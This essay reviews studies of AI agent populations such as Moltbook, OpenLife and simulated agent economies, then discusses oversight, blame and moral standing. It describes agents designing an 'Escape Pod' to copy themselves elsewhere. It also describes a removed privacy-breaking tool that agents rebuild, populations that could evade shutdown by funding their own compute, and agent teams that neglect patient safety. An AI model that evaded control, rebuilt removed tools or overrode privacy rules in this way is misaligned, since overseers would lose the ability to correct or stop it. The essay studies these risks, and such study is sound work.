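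The largest population with good records is on Moltbook, a discussion site launched in January 2026 where AI agents post, comment and vote. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers the site's first eight months, with almost 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 40 days in more detail.

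These agents interact often, but not deeply. In the first 40 days, 85.6 percent of discussions consisted only of direct replies to the original post, and 91.4 percent of authors never commented under their own posts. Only 3.3 percent of the links between agents ran in both directions, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. Longer discussions more often included replies to comments. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2 percent of discussions with at least 25 comments had none. But even a lively discussion doesn't show that the agents need one another, because an agent that never received a reply could keep posting for as long as its program ran.

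Moltbook has also persisted. In October 2026 it still received about 10,000 posts a day, although the number of agents active each week had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak of about 124,000. The way comments tailed off as a post aged was similar in all seven months that De Marzo and colleagues compared. So the network kept a stable pattern of activity even though most of its early members became inactive. An ecosystem can persist like this because its parts maintain one another or because something outside it keeps supplying what it needs.

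Much of what Moltbook needs comes from outside. Its agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers. Once an owner adds Moltbook to an agent's regular tasks, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows it. The checklist is a constraint, since it shapes each visit and is the same afterwards. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to identify six changes, and compared activity before and after each one:

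- Limits on new agents cut their average number of actions on the first day from 32.9 to 4.0.
- A ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main forum was followed by an 83 percent drop in such posts there, though their share of the forum's posts only fell from 40.5 to 35.7 percent.
- A complete redesign of the checklist was followed by a 48 percent drop in posts.
- An early limit on comments had no visible effect.

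These comparisons have no control group, and the site was changing quickly for other reasons. The first result is still fairly convincing, because comments and exploration fell sharply while posts per new agent hardly changed. The limit on posts was close to the number new agents were already writing, whereas a general loss of activity would have reduced posts too.

In the dependence graph, an arrow runs from the instruction files to the agents, but Moltbook's operators maintain the files, not the agents. The agents alone therefore don't form a loop through these files. A larger system that included the operators might contain one, since the operators may respond to what the agents post, as they presumably did with the cryptocurrency ban.

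The agents don't depend on Moltbook for their upkeep either, although it needs them to write its content. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that they have other jobs, such as writing code or serving as personal assistants, and take part in Moltbook on the side. So if the site closed, their owners would still have reasons to keep them running.

It's unclear how many people are involved. The security firm Wiz found about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost 107,000 linked accounts on the social network X, nearly all with a single agent. The two counts cover different sets of agents, since most registered agents never posted. One person can also have several X accounts.

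### An accidental removal test

A security breach soon after Moltbook's launch forced the site offline for about 44 hours, which created something close to a removal experiment. When the site returned on 3 February, the agents' old logins no longer worked, and their owners had to restore them by hand. A login is a constraint because it lets an agent post many times without being used up. The agents could not regenerate their logins themselves, so step 5 gives a fairly clear answer.

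Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, uses the shutdown to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting. Li divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. A ratio below 0.5 suggests a regular schedule, and one above 1 suggests human prompting. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent of the agents posting had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li concludes that the agents prompted by people came back first.

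That is plausible, but the measure can misclassify automatic agents as human-influenced. On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes. A perfectly automatic agent that posted at every check might have ten gaps of four hours and then ninety of half an hour. Its average gap would be 0.85 hours and the standard deviation 1.05 hours, giving a ratio of 1.24, which Li's measure would classify as human-influenced. When Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, they found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents they examined, and took the bursts of activity as a sign of automation.

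Li also reports that 75.4 percent of the agents originally classed as autonomous disappeared. Some owners may not have noticed that their agents needed new logins. But many other agents left too. Of those with at least five actions in the first 40 days, 92.7 percent had been silent for more than two days when data collection ended, though some may have returned later.

The shutdown shows that Moltbook's population depended on people to restore it. Because it affected the site and every login at once, it can't show whether any agent depended on another. To test that, researchers would have to remove some agents while leaving the site and the other agents' logins alone.

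### Agents that must earn their keep

*OpenLife* is a more direct attempt to build AI agents that maintain themselves. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents long-term memory, internet access and a limited budget, and watched them for about twelve weeks. The agents had no assigned tasks and were supposed to earn enough to stay running.

None of the agents in OpenLife managed to support itself. They all used up the starting balance of $600 before they earned enough, and from 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. In June an agent named sami sold a book of its essays for $5. OpenLife was far below the break-even point that Qu and colleagues set for a self-funding agent. It ran on models from early 2026 or before, so newer agents might earn more. Masumori and colleagues also blame the internet's sign-up checks and phone verification, which are designed for human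 users.

The agents did maintain some of what they relied on:

| Constraint | What it shapes | Who renews it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | What an agent recalls | The agent's background programs |
| Policy and self-description | How an agent acts after it wakes | The agent |
| Budget | How much an agent can do | The researchers, apart from the $5 |
| Online accounts | Where an agent can post or sell | People |
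| Underlying model | Every response | AI developers |

The first two rows may form a small loop within each agent. An agent's memories guide how it rewrites its policy, and the policy guides the activity that produces new memories. This could be closure inside one agent, even if the six agents together aren't closed. To test this, researchers could stop an agent from updating its policy and see whether its memory becomes less useful over the following months.

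People did a lot of the other maintenance. At first, the agents woke every five minutes, and one spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval. They also repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge this and claim neither closure nor full autonomy for OpenLife.

The agents showed signs that they might help maintain one another. When one discovered that an online marketplace was a scam, it warned the rest. They also designed a protocol called "Escape Pod". Once the group agreed that an agent's computer had died, an encrypted copy of that agent could move elsewhere. If this worked, the group would be regenerating its own members. An experiment could test this by shutting down one agent's computer and seeing whether the others got the agent running again without human help. Masumori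 and colleagues didn't set out to run such controlled tests, and when the money ran out they supplied more instead of letting the agents stop.

### A world where agents can run out of energy

In *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026), agents that ran out of energy stopped permanently. The study ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents and a limit of 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 units a day to stay active, plus 0.08 for every call to the AI model. Agents could give one another energy, but they could only add to the total by solving computer security puzzles supplied by the experimenters, which yielded 14, 22 or 34 units each.

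The totals for the 12 main worlds show how far the agents were from supporting themselves. They were active for 791 agent-days (one agent active for one day) and made 18,349 calls, so their costs were

3 × 791 + 0.08 × 18,349 ≈ 3,841 units.

They earned 944 units, about a quarter of that. Nearly all the rest came from the energy they started with. The puzzles on offer were worth 70 units a day in each world. At their average rate of calls, six agents would have used about 29 a day, so there was enough work to support them all. But the agents solved only 62 puzzles in total.

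The agents did sometimes keep one another active. The 12 worlds had 86 transfers of energy, and 34 of them went to agents that would otherwise have had too little energy to cover the next daily charge. In 30 of those cases, the recipient was still active after the charge. The average transfer was only about 1.6 units, roughly half a day's charge, so this help usually didn't keep agents active for much longer.

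Unlike most software, the agents in this simulation wear out. Two agents that kept each other's energy above zero could form a closed pair, with the puzzles as a boundary condition, as sunlight is for an ecosystem. Zhang and Shang found 20 loans across all their worlds, in which the recipient sent energy back within a day. That is a step towards mutual upkeep, but a repayment may come when the lender doesn't need it. The evidence would be stronger if it showed agents rescuing those that had earlier rescued them.

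Zhang and Shang also removed parts of the arrangement. In one world without puzzles, the agents talked and held elections but never transferred energy. In four others, agents could continue however little energy they had. Transfers fell from 41 in the matching ordinary worlds to 1, and rescues from 12 to none, while the agents kept competing for puzzles. This is good evidence that the agents supported one another because running out of energy had consequences. But Zhang and Shang set those consequences, and the agents had no way to restore them. When Zhang and Shang instead deleted the sentence telling agents to survive, rescues continued at about the same rate, and all six agents still ran out of energy in each of the four worlds.

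### Do populations depend on roles instead of members?

A population might need certain jobs done without needing any particular agent to do them, as in Zhang and Shang's simulated elections. In half of the main worlds, the winner decided who got which puzzle. In the other half, the winner had only a title, and the system assigned puzzles at random. These worlds averaged 2.7 more days on which nobody was assigned work. So having an agent in the role of allocating work made a difference, whoever that agent was. But the agents didn't create or maintain the role, since the experimenters had built the elections into the simulation.

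Roles may also be too unstable for a population to depend on. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran more than 20,000 tasks with groups of 4 to 256 agents. In the most successful arrangement, the agents took turns in a fixed order. Each saw the work of those before it and chose its own role, or chose to do nothing. Across the experiments with freely chosen roles, eight agents produced 5,006 different role names, inventing roles for new tasks instead of settling into regular jobs.

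The role names make the variety look somewhat greater than it is, because a "security auditor" and a "data protection reviewer" might do the same work. To tell whether a role persists, researchers would need to look at what each agent contributes. If some agent always checks the final answer, checking might be a stable role even though its name and the agent doing it keep changing.

If even the underlying jobs change from task to task, the population probably doesn't depend on its members or roles over time. The stable constraints would be the AI model and the rules for working together. The rules had a large effect on quality. With the same model, groups that took turns scored 0.724, while groups whose members all chose roles at once scored 0.503. But Dochkina supplied both the model and the rules, and the agents' work maintained neither.

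Dochkina also removed agents from groups of 32, including the "hub" agents with the most connections, and the quality of the work recovered within one round. This suggests that no single agent was essential, but it tells us little about groups with freely chosen roles, because these tests used more structured arrangements. In one such arrangement, where agents built up records of their skills, roles became quite stable, and Dochkina's measure of role stability rose from 0.75 with four agents to 0.91 with 64.

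Quick recovery doesn't show that the group regenerated anything, either, because it may have had spare agents. In a separate experiment with 256 agents, about 45 percent did nothing, and the work was no better than with 64. A better test would stop all the agents from doing one job. For example, researchers could prevent every agent from checking answers for a while, then see whether the group starts checking again without being told to.

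### A simulated year at the office

Other researchers give agents fixed roles from the start. In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026) simulated a year at a software company with 15 agents as its boss, managers and workers. The company broke its yearly goals into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans, and stored finished work for use in later tasks.

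With the best-performing model, the simulated company completed about 82 percent of its monthly checkpoints on time and 93 percent eventually. With the weakest model that could produce usable plans, it eventually completed 68 percent of its weekly checkpoints. Weaker models also tended to give too much work to a few roles. The completion rates come from summaries written during the simulation, so they are a better guide to whether the plans stayed coherent than to whether the company did useful work.

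The simulation sustains a set of plans and a growing record of work. The record is a plausible constraint, since an old report can guide a new task without being used up. But the researchers supplied the roles, the lines of authority and the planning procedure, and kept the role definitions fixed. If none of these ever deteriorates, the agents don't need to renew them, and the company can run for a simulated year without closure.

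Zhu and colleagues disturbed the company from outside. After news of a technological change, for instance, the company moved work towards engineering. This shows that it can adapt its plans, but to test for closure they would have to let something it depends on wear out.

### Markets for agents, and a mathematical model

A market could connect many such companies. *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes OneManCompany, a system in which a human chief executive runs a company of AI agents. When the company lacks a skill, an AI agent in charge of personnel searches an online market and suggests candidates for the executive to approve. The company can also package its best agents, with what they have learned, and offer them to others through the market.

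This could become a loop in which companies rely on the market for new agents and the market relies on companies for improved ones. But people also upload agents to the market and review them, so the market might do well without getting any improved agents back from companies. Yu and colleagues report that their system succeeded on 84.67 percent of the tasks in a software development test, but this measures what a company can produce, not whether the market keeps itself supplied. Researchers could test that by blocking uploads by people for a few months and seeing whether the agents on offer still kept up with changes in software.

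Sharing skills isn't enough for closure either. A study cited by Zerhoudi and colleagues found that about 18 percent of 39,026 posts on Moltbook contained language encouraging other agents to act. But an agent may ignore such a post, or follow it and gain nothing. The sharing would be part of a closed loop only if the skills kept other agents working and those agents helped keep the skills up to date.

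Garnier's mathematical model multiplies the output of each family of agents by a factor Nᵏ for every other family, where N is the other family's size and k measures its influence. If k is positive, a family produces nothing once the other family is gone. Two families that affect each other this way look like a closed pair.

But needing another family in order to produce something is not the same as needing it in order to survive. If the orchestrator, the program that divides up computing power, values each family's output by its logarithm, each family settles at a size of

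N = wη/c,

where w is the weight the program gives to the family's output, η measures how much output grows with the family's size, and c is the cost of one agent. The sizes of the other families don't appear in this formula. Two families could therefore be very useful to each other's work while the program kept each at the same size regardless of the other.

Garnier also proves that, under some conditions, the families in a population of this kind can grow and shrink in cycles without any outside disturbance. The proof isn't evidence that any existing population does this.

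### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies shows a population of AI agents maintaining itself as a closed system, or decisively tests whether one could. Dochkina removed agents but measured the quality of their answers, not the condition of whatever kept the group working. Zhang and Shang removed conditions that only the experimenters could restore. The shutdown on Moltbook disrupted everything at once.

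A decisive experiment would start with a population that already repairs its own tools, tests and notes. Researchers would keep supplying the models, computers and any other agreed boundary conditions, but stop making repairs. They would then delete part of one item, along with its backups, and record whether the other items deteriorated and whether the agents rebuilt the missing part.

AI agents are easier to study than rock pools in one respect, because researchers can copy the whole population. They could delete some of the tests from one copy and something of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as old reports, from another. In a third copy, they could delete both the tests and any other program that might do the same job. Researchers would need to repeat each deletion on several copies, since AI agents can behave differently even from the same starting point.

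The experiment would also have to last long enough for tools to stop working. Suppose 5 percent of the working tools fail each week without tests, but only 1 percent with them. After two weeks, 90 percent of the tools would still work without tests and 98 percent with them, a gap that would be easy to miss in a small library. After 20 weeks, the figures would be about 36 and 82 percent. Each copy would also have to receive the same series of software updates, because the tools might never fail if the surrounding software never changed.

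## What follows for oversight, responsibility and moral standing?

Researchers haven't yet found a closed population of AI agents, so any practical consequences are conditional. Closure is not sufficient for agency, so a population could be closed without being an agent. Such a population would maintain itself without trying to, which would make it harder to supervise and make it harder to hold anyone responsible for what it does. It might also raise the question of whether people owe it anything.

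### A tool that comes back

Suppose the invented data-cleaning company discovers that one of its agents' tools checks customers' addresses by sending them to an outside website, which breaks a privacy rule. An engineer deletes the tool. That night a test fails because it still requires corrected addresses. By morning, an agent has found a note in the memory about how the old tool worked and has written a new one that uses the same website.

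The tool came back because the tools, tests and memory maintain one another, not because any agent was trying to protect it. The agent that rebuilt it had instructions to repair whatever failed a test, and would have done the same for any other tool. An engineer who checked every agent's goals would find nothing about addresses or keeping anything running. To get rid of the tool, the engineer would also have to change the test and the note.

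People who worry about AI systems resisting shutdown are usually thinking of a system with a goal, which has a reason to avoid being switched off before reaching it. Checking each agent's goals is a sensible precaution, and it would still be necessary in a closed population, where a single agent with a bad goal could do a lot of harm. But these checks could miss a population that persists without any agent having that as a goal.

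A closed population can still be easy to disturb. Two molecules that speed up each other's production can decline together, and a loop with only one copy of each part may be fragile. The company's tool came back because the tests and the memory both held information about it and an agent was free to do the repair. Overseers would therefore need to know both whether a population is closed and how quickly it repairs itself.

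### When each agent passes its check

Problems that appear only in groups of agents can arise without closure. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They describe six ways groups fail. For instance, agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input, or agents may reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. Their guidance is for organisations that control all the agents involved. Agents with different owners would be harder to assess.

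Testing agents one at a time can miss such a problem. Suppose ten agents each choose between two services, and each service can handle five agents. If each agent flips its own coin, the services handle about 8.8 agents on average. If all ten follow the same coin flip, they all go to one service, which handles only five. In both cases each agent chooses each service half the time, so testing the agents individually would not reveal the difference.

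*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with groups of nine agents. The researchers gave every agent a number, either the same one for the whole group or a different one for each member. Across all the groups, the two conditions used the same set of numbers and prompts, so they differed only in whether the members of a group shared a number. In two of the models, Sol and Gemini, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly.

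Shared information can also have lasting effects. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents that received the same warning kept avoiding the emptier road, which left the group worse off. Of the 240 human participants, 129 had average travel times under 60 minutes, but none of the agents did. The researchers attribute this to similar models reacting to the same information, and recommend testing whole populations and reporting results separately for people and AI agents. Mixed groups did better overall than all-agent groups, but when agents were the majority in a mixed group, they did worse than the people.

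### Hubs, connectors and supplies

An overseer who wanted to change a closed population would have to decide where to intervene, and pollination networks offer a rough guide. *Robustness of Alpine Pollination Networks* (Santamaría, Galeano and colleagues, 2014) uses four roles that Olesen and colleagues defined. A module hub has many links within its own module, a connector links several modules, a network hub does both, and a peripheral species has few links.

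Olesen and colleagues predict that losing a module hub may break up its module while hardly affecting the others. Losing a connector may instead split the network into separate modules, each still intact.

Suppose the company adds a second team of agents to write sales forecasts, and the two teams exchange requests through a messaging service, which is a connector. Within the data-cleaning team, nearly every tool relies on the test suite, so the suite is a module hub. If the data-cleaning team is doing harm, disabling its test suite should gradually stop that team without affecting the forecasting team. Shutting down the messaging service would be better if a faulty procedure is spreading from one team to the other.

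The effect of shutting down the messaging service between two teams of agents depends on closure. If each team's tools, tests and notes maintain one another, the shutdown leaves two closed systems running. If each team needs the other to update its tests, neither can maintain itself after the shutdown, and both slowly deteriorate. An operator could therefore end up stopping everything when trying only to contain a fault, or leave two separate populations running when trying to stop everything.

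The ecological evidence supports the general idea better than the detailed predictions. Santamaría and colleagues simulated extinctions in 12 mountain pollination networks. Removing species in order from most links to fewest did the most damage, and the reverse order did the least. In the most fragile case, removing a fifth of the species on one side left at least half of those on the other side with no partners. But the simulation assumed that a species survives until it has lost every partner. Santamaría and colleagues say better predictions would require knowing how much species need their partners and whether they find new ones.

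*An empirical attack tolerance test alters the structure and species richness* tested such predictions in a field experiment in the Czech Republic. In each of three small grasslands, researchers clipped all the flowers of the plant species that attracted the most visitors, then those of the next most visited, until they had removed four species. They left a fourth grassland alone for comparison. Pollinators disappeared faster than three standard models predicted, and the models were also wrong about which species would disappear. The networks became more modular, as expected after losing plants that connected their parts, although many insects switched to other flowers. The experiment lasted only about two weeks, and the researchers counted pollinators as gone if nobody recorded them again, so some may have just flown elsewhere.

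Among AI agents too, losing a well-connected part can probably do more damage than one would expect from a diagram. The detailed predictions are less likely to carry over, because AI agents can change partners or take on new roles within minutes, and Dochkina's groups recovered quickly after losing their hub agents. The most important hubs and connectors may therefore be tests, records and services, which can be harder to replace than an agent. For example, a population may be able to lose an agent that exchanges thousands of messages but still depend on a file that agents open once a month.

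Cutting off outside supplies may be the most reliable way to control a population of agents. The company's population can't produce its own model weights or cloud account, just as Moltbook's agents couldn't restore their logins after the breach. Withdrawing a supply also stops useful work, so it is better as a last resort than as a routine correction. It works only while someone else controls the supply. If the agents earned their own money and rented computers from several providers, no single provider could stop them by closing an account. Overseers should watch for such changes even if every agent's goals stay the same.

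### Who is responsible?

A forest isn't to blame for a fire, even if its shrubs promote burning. Likewise, a closed population that isn't itself an agent can't be blamed for harm or have a duty to prevent it. Any blame or duties would fall on people and their organisations.

In the case of the address tool, the company that operates the agents is the most obvious candidate for blame, because it let them create tools without approval and could have changed that rule. The model's developer might share the blame if it knew that the model tended to ignore privacy rules. The customers wanted correct addresses, but they had no say in how the agents checked them.

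Blame would be harder to assign if nobody had set up the population as a whole. Suppose agents from three companies use a free public tool library. Over time, one company's agents come to write most of the tools, another's test them and the third's keep the instructions up to date. The library is now part of a loop that none of the companies planned. If a faulty tool causes harm, each company may have taken reasonable care with its own agents, and nobody might be to blame.

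Somebody could still have a duty to fix the problem. A map of dependences would help identify who can, because it shows who controls the conditions the population needs. But being able to stop something isn't enough to create a duty to do so. A cloud provider could shut down almost anything on its computers, but it may not know what its customers' agents are doing, and a shutdown might harm people who rely on them. It would be better to agree in advance who has to act, for example by making one company responsible for the shared library.

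If List and Pettit are right that a group can be an agent without maintaining itself, some AI agent populations might be agents. That wouldn't automatically excuse the people who built them, just as a company's guilt doesn't automatically excuse its directors.

### When safety is nobody's job

A similar problem arises inside teams of AI agents. People tend to do less about an emergency when others are present, which psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility". In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in five of Anthropic's Claude models. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. They asked whether agents in a team failed to prevent harm that an agent on its own would have prevented, not who was to blame for it.

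In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it chose them perfectly, the average cost would be

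(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to sacrifice to save money. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

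To explain the gap, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams on average across models. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they accounted for 84 percent of it. The model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which might have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. The behaviours also weren't assigned at random, so the calculation alone can't prove that they caused the gap.

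Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's code. A group chat helped with some models. Putting one agent in charge of safety and letting it change any file worked better, but the only reliable solution was to combine this with a safety document written by the manager. The document seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program.

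A second task, building a news recommender, gave less clear results. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. So diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis results well, but not every team failure.

### Sharing without a common goal

The agents in those teams worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different people but had to share something. It compared a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

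| What the agents shared | Measure | Coordinator | Team | A change that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% | An extra agent to lead the team |
| Queue for software changes | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% | Telling agents the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | Stricter booking instructions |
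| Group order or booking | One user's specific request honoured | About twice the team's rate | | Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages |

With a shared computing budget, larger teams left more of their members idle. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. In teams of four and eight, adding an agent to lead the team and rank jobs by value produced better results than the coordinator did. This is consistent with the idea that no agent had taken responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

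Naming an agent responsible helps only if that agent has the information it needs. When the researchers reran failed group orders with Opus 5, 47 percent succeeded if only a leader could check out, compared with 46 percent if nothing changed. The problem was that agents often placed the order before reading a message about what someone wanted. When the system made them read their messages first, 73 percent succeeded.

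Better communication doesn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could still see the shared calendar and patient notes. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that shared systems that arise on their own may have no leader and nobody able to appoint one.

Neither study tests closure, because the researchers supplied the models, tools and resources, and the agents didn't have to keep one another working. But the same failures could matter in a closed population. If each agent did only its assigned task, the tests or notes that everyone relied on might go out of date because updating them was nobody's job. Diffusion of responsibility could then break closure as well as make the population less safe.

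### Could a closed system have a good of its own?

Something has moral standing if people should take it into account for its own sake. It doesn't have to be capable of acting rightly or wrongly. Babies have moral standing, for example, but no duties. So the fact that a closed population isn't an agent doesn't rule out that it has moral standing. One argument that it might starts from purpose:

1. Anything with a purpose of its own has a good of its own, which means that things can go well or badly for it.
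2. A closed system has a purpose of its own, namely to maintain itself.
3. Therefore, a closed system has a good of its own.

In *Teleology and biocentrism*, Holm (2017) examines an argument of this kind for biocentrism, the view that every living thing has a good of its own. Biocentrists need to identify a kind of purpose that an oak has and a thermostat lacks, which Holm calls the problem of scope. The organizational account seems to provide one, since an oak maintains itself and a thermostat doesn't. But Holm notes that candle flames and hurricanes might also have a rudimentary form of closure. If they do, the argument supports the broader view that anything with a purpose of its own has a good of its own, whether or not it is alive.

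Ecosystems might count as closed under the later definition, although flames don't. Some advocates of ecological closure therefore extend the argument to ecosystems and add that if an ecosystem has value in itself, people have a duty to help it last.

El-Hani and other advocates of ecological closure also warn that a society practising slavery might be closed, and would then seem to have a good of its own. They reply that the good of a system includes the good of its parts, so a society that harms its members in this way has no such good. They suggest that conflicts between a system and its parts generally involve a malfunction, but leave a full defence for later.

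Their verdict on slavery is right, but it doesn't follow from closure. A society might sustain itself for centuries partly through forced labour, and by the standard of self-maintenance, nothing in it would be malfunctioning. To condemn it, we have to care about the people in it for reasons unrelated to whether the society lasts.

### Would the argument cover AI agents?

If the argument works for a closed meadow, it seems to work for a closed population of AI agents too. The company's tools, tests and memory would have a good of their own, and permanently shutting them down would be bad for them. If the duty to help such systems persist also applied, the company would have a moral reason to keep them running, even if they had become useless or harmful.

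One could resist this conclusion by denying that such a population could be closed in the relevant sense. Some theorists of closure think closure is very unlikely outside biology.

One could also argue that the purposes of artifacts are derivative, because people made them to serve people's ends. The company's tools, for example, exist to clean data for customers. But suppose a laboratory designed a bacterium from scratch to clean up oil. It would maintain itself just as a natural bacterium does, so it would be odd to say that only the natural one had a good of its own. If design doesn't matter for the bacterium, it can't by itself show that the AI agents lack a good of their own.

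A third objection distinguishes goals from by-products. Each organism in an ecosystem pursues its own survival, and the stability of the whole may just be a by-product. Environmental philosophers have used this distinction to argue that organisms can have interests but ecosystems can't. It also fits the AI population well, where the address tool came back as a by-product of agents repairing failed tests. But McShane argues in *Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited* that the standard case for saying organisms have a good of their own and ecosystems don't is flawed, so this objection may not settle the matter.

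It is also unclear whose good is at stake. In the imagined valley, the discovery that midges fertilised the trees reduced the count of closed systems from two to one. On this argument, the number of systems with a good of their own would also fall from two to one, although nothing in the valley had changed. That number would also depend on how ecologists grouped the species, which would be a strange way to find out how many things deserve consideration.

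### Function, value and sentience

Even if a closed population had a good of its own, people wouldn't necessarily have a reason to promote it. Suppose a group of AI agents ran online scams, paid for its computers with the proceeds and maintained its tools. Those tools would have functions, and a tool that stopped fooling victims would be malfunctioning. We would still have good reason to shut the group down. Advocates of ecological closure agree that the norms in their theory describe only what a system needs in order to continue, and that what people ought to do requires a separate ethical argument. Premise 1 of the argument from purpose is open to a similar challenge, because even if it is true, having a good of one's own might not be enough for moral standing.

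Many philosophers think moral standing requires sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings rather than ecosystems* defends this view on the grounds that ecosystems, unlike the animals in them, can't feel anything. On this view, draining a pond may be wrong because of what it does to the frogs, but we owe nothing to the pond itself. Closure isn't evidence of sentience, because parts can maintain one another without anything feeling pleasure or pain. So if moral standing requires sentience, closure alone wouldn't give it to a population of AI agents.

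Individual AI agents might still matter if they were sentient, because they would then have moral standing whether or not their population was closed. The example of slavery would also become relevant in a different way. A population could maintain itself very well while its members suffered, and on this view its persistence would not justify their treatment.
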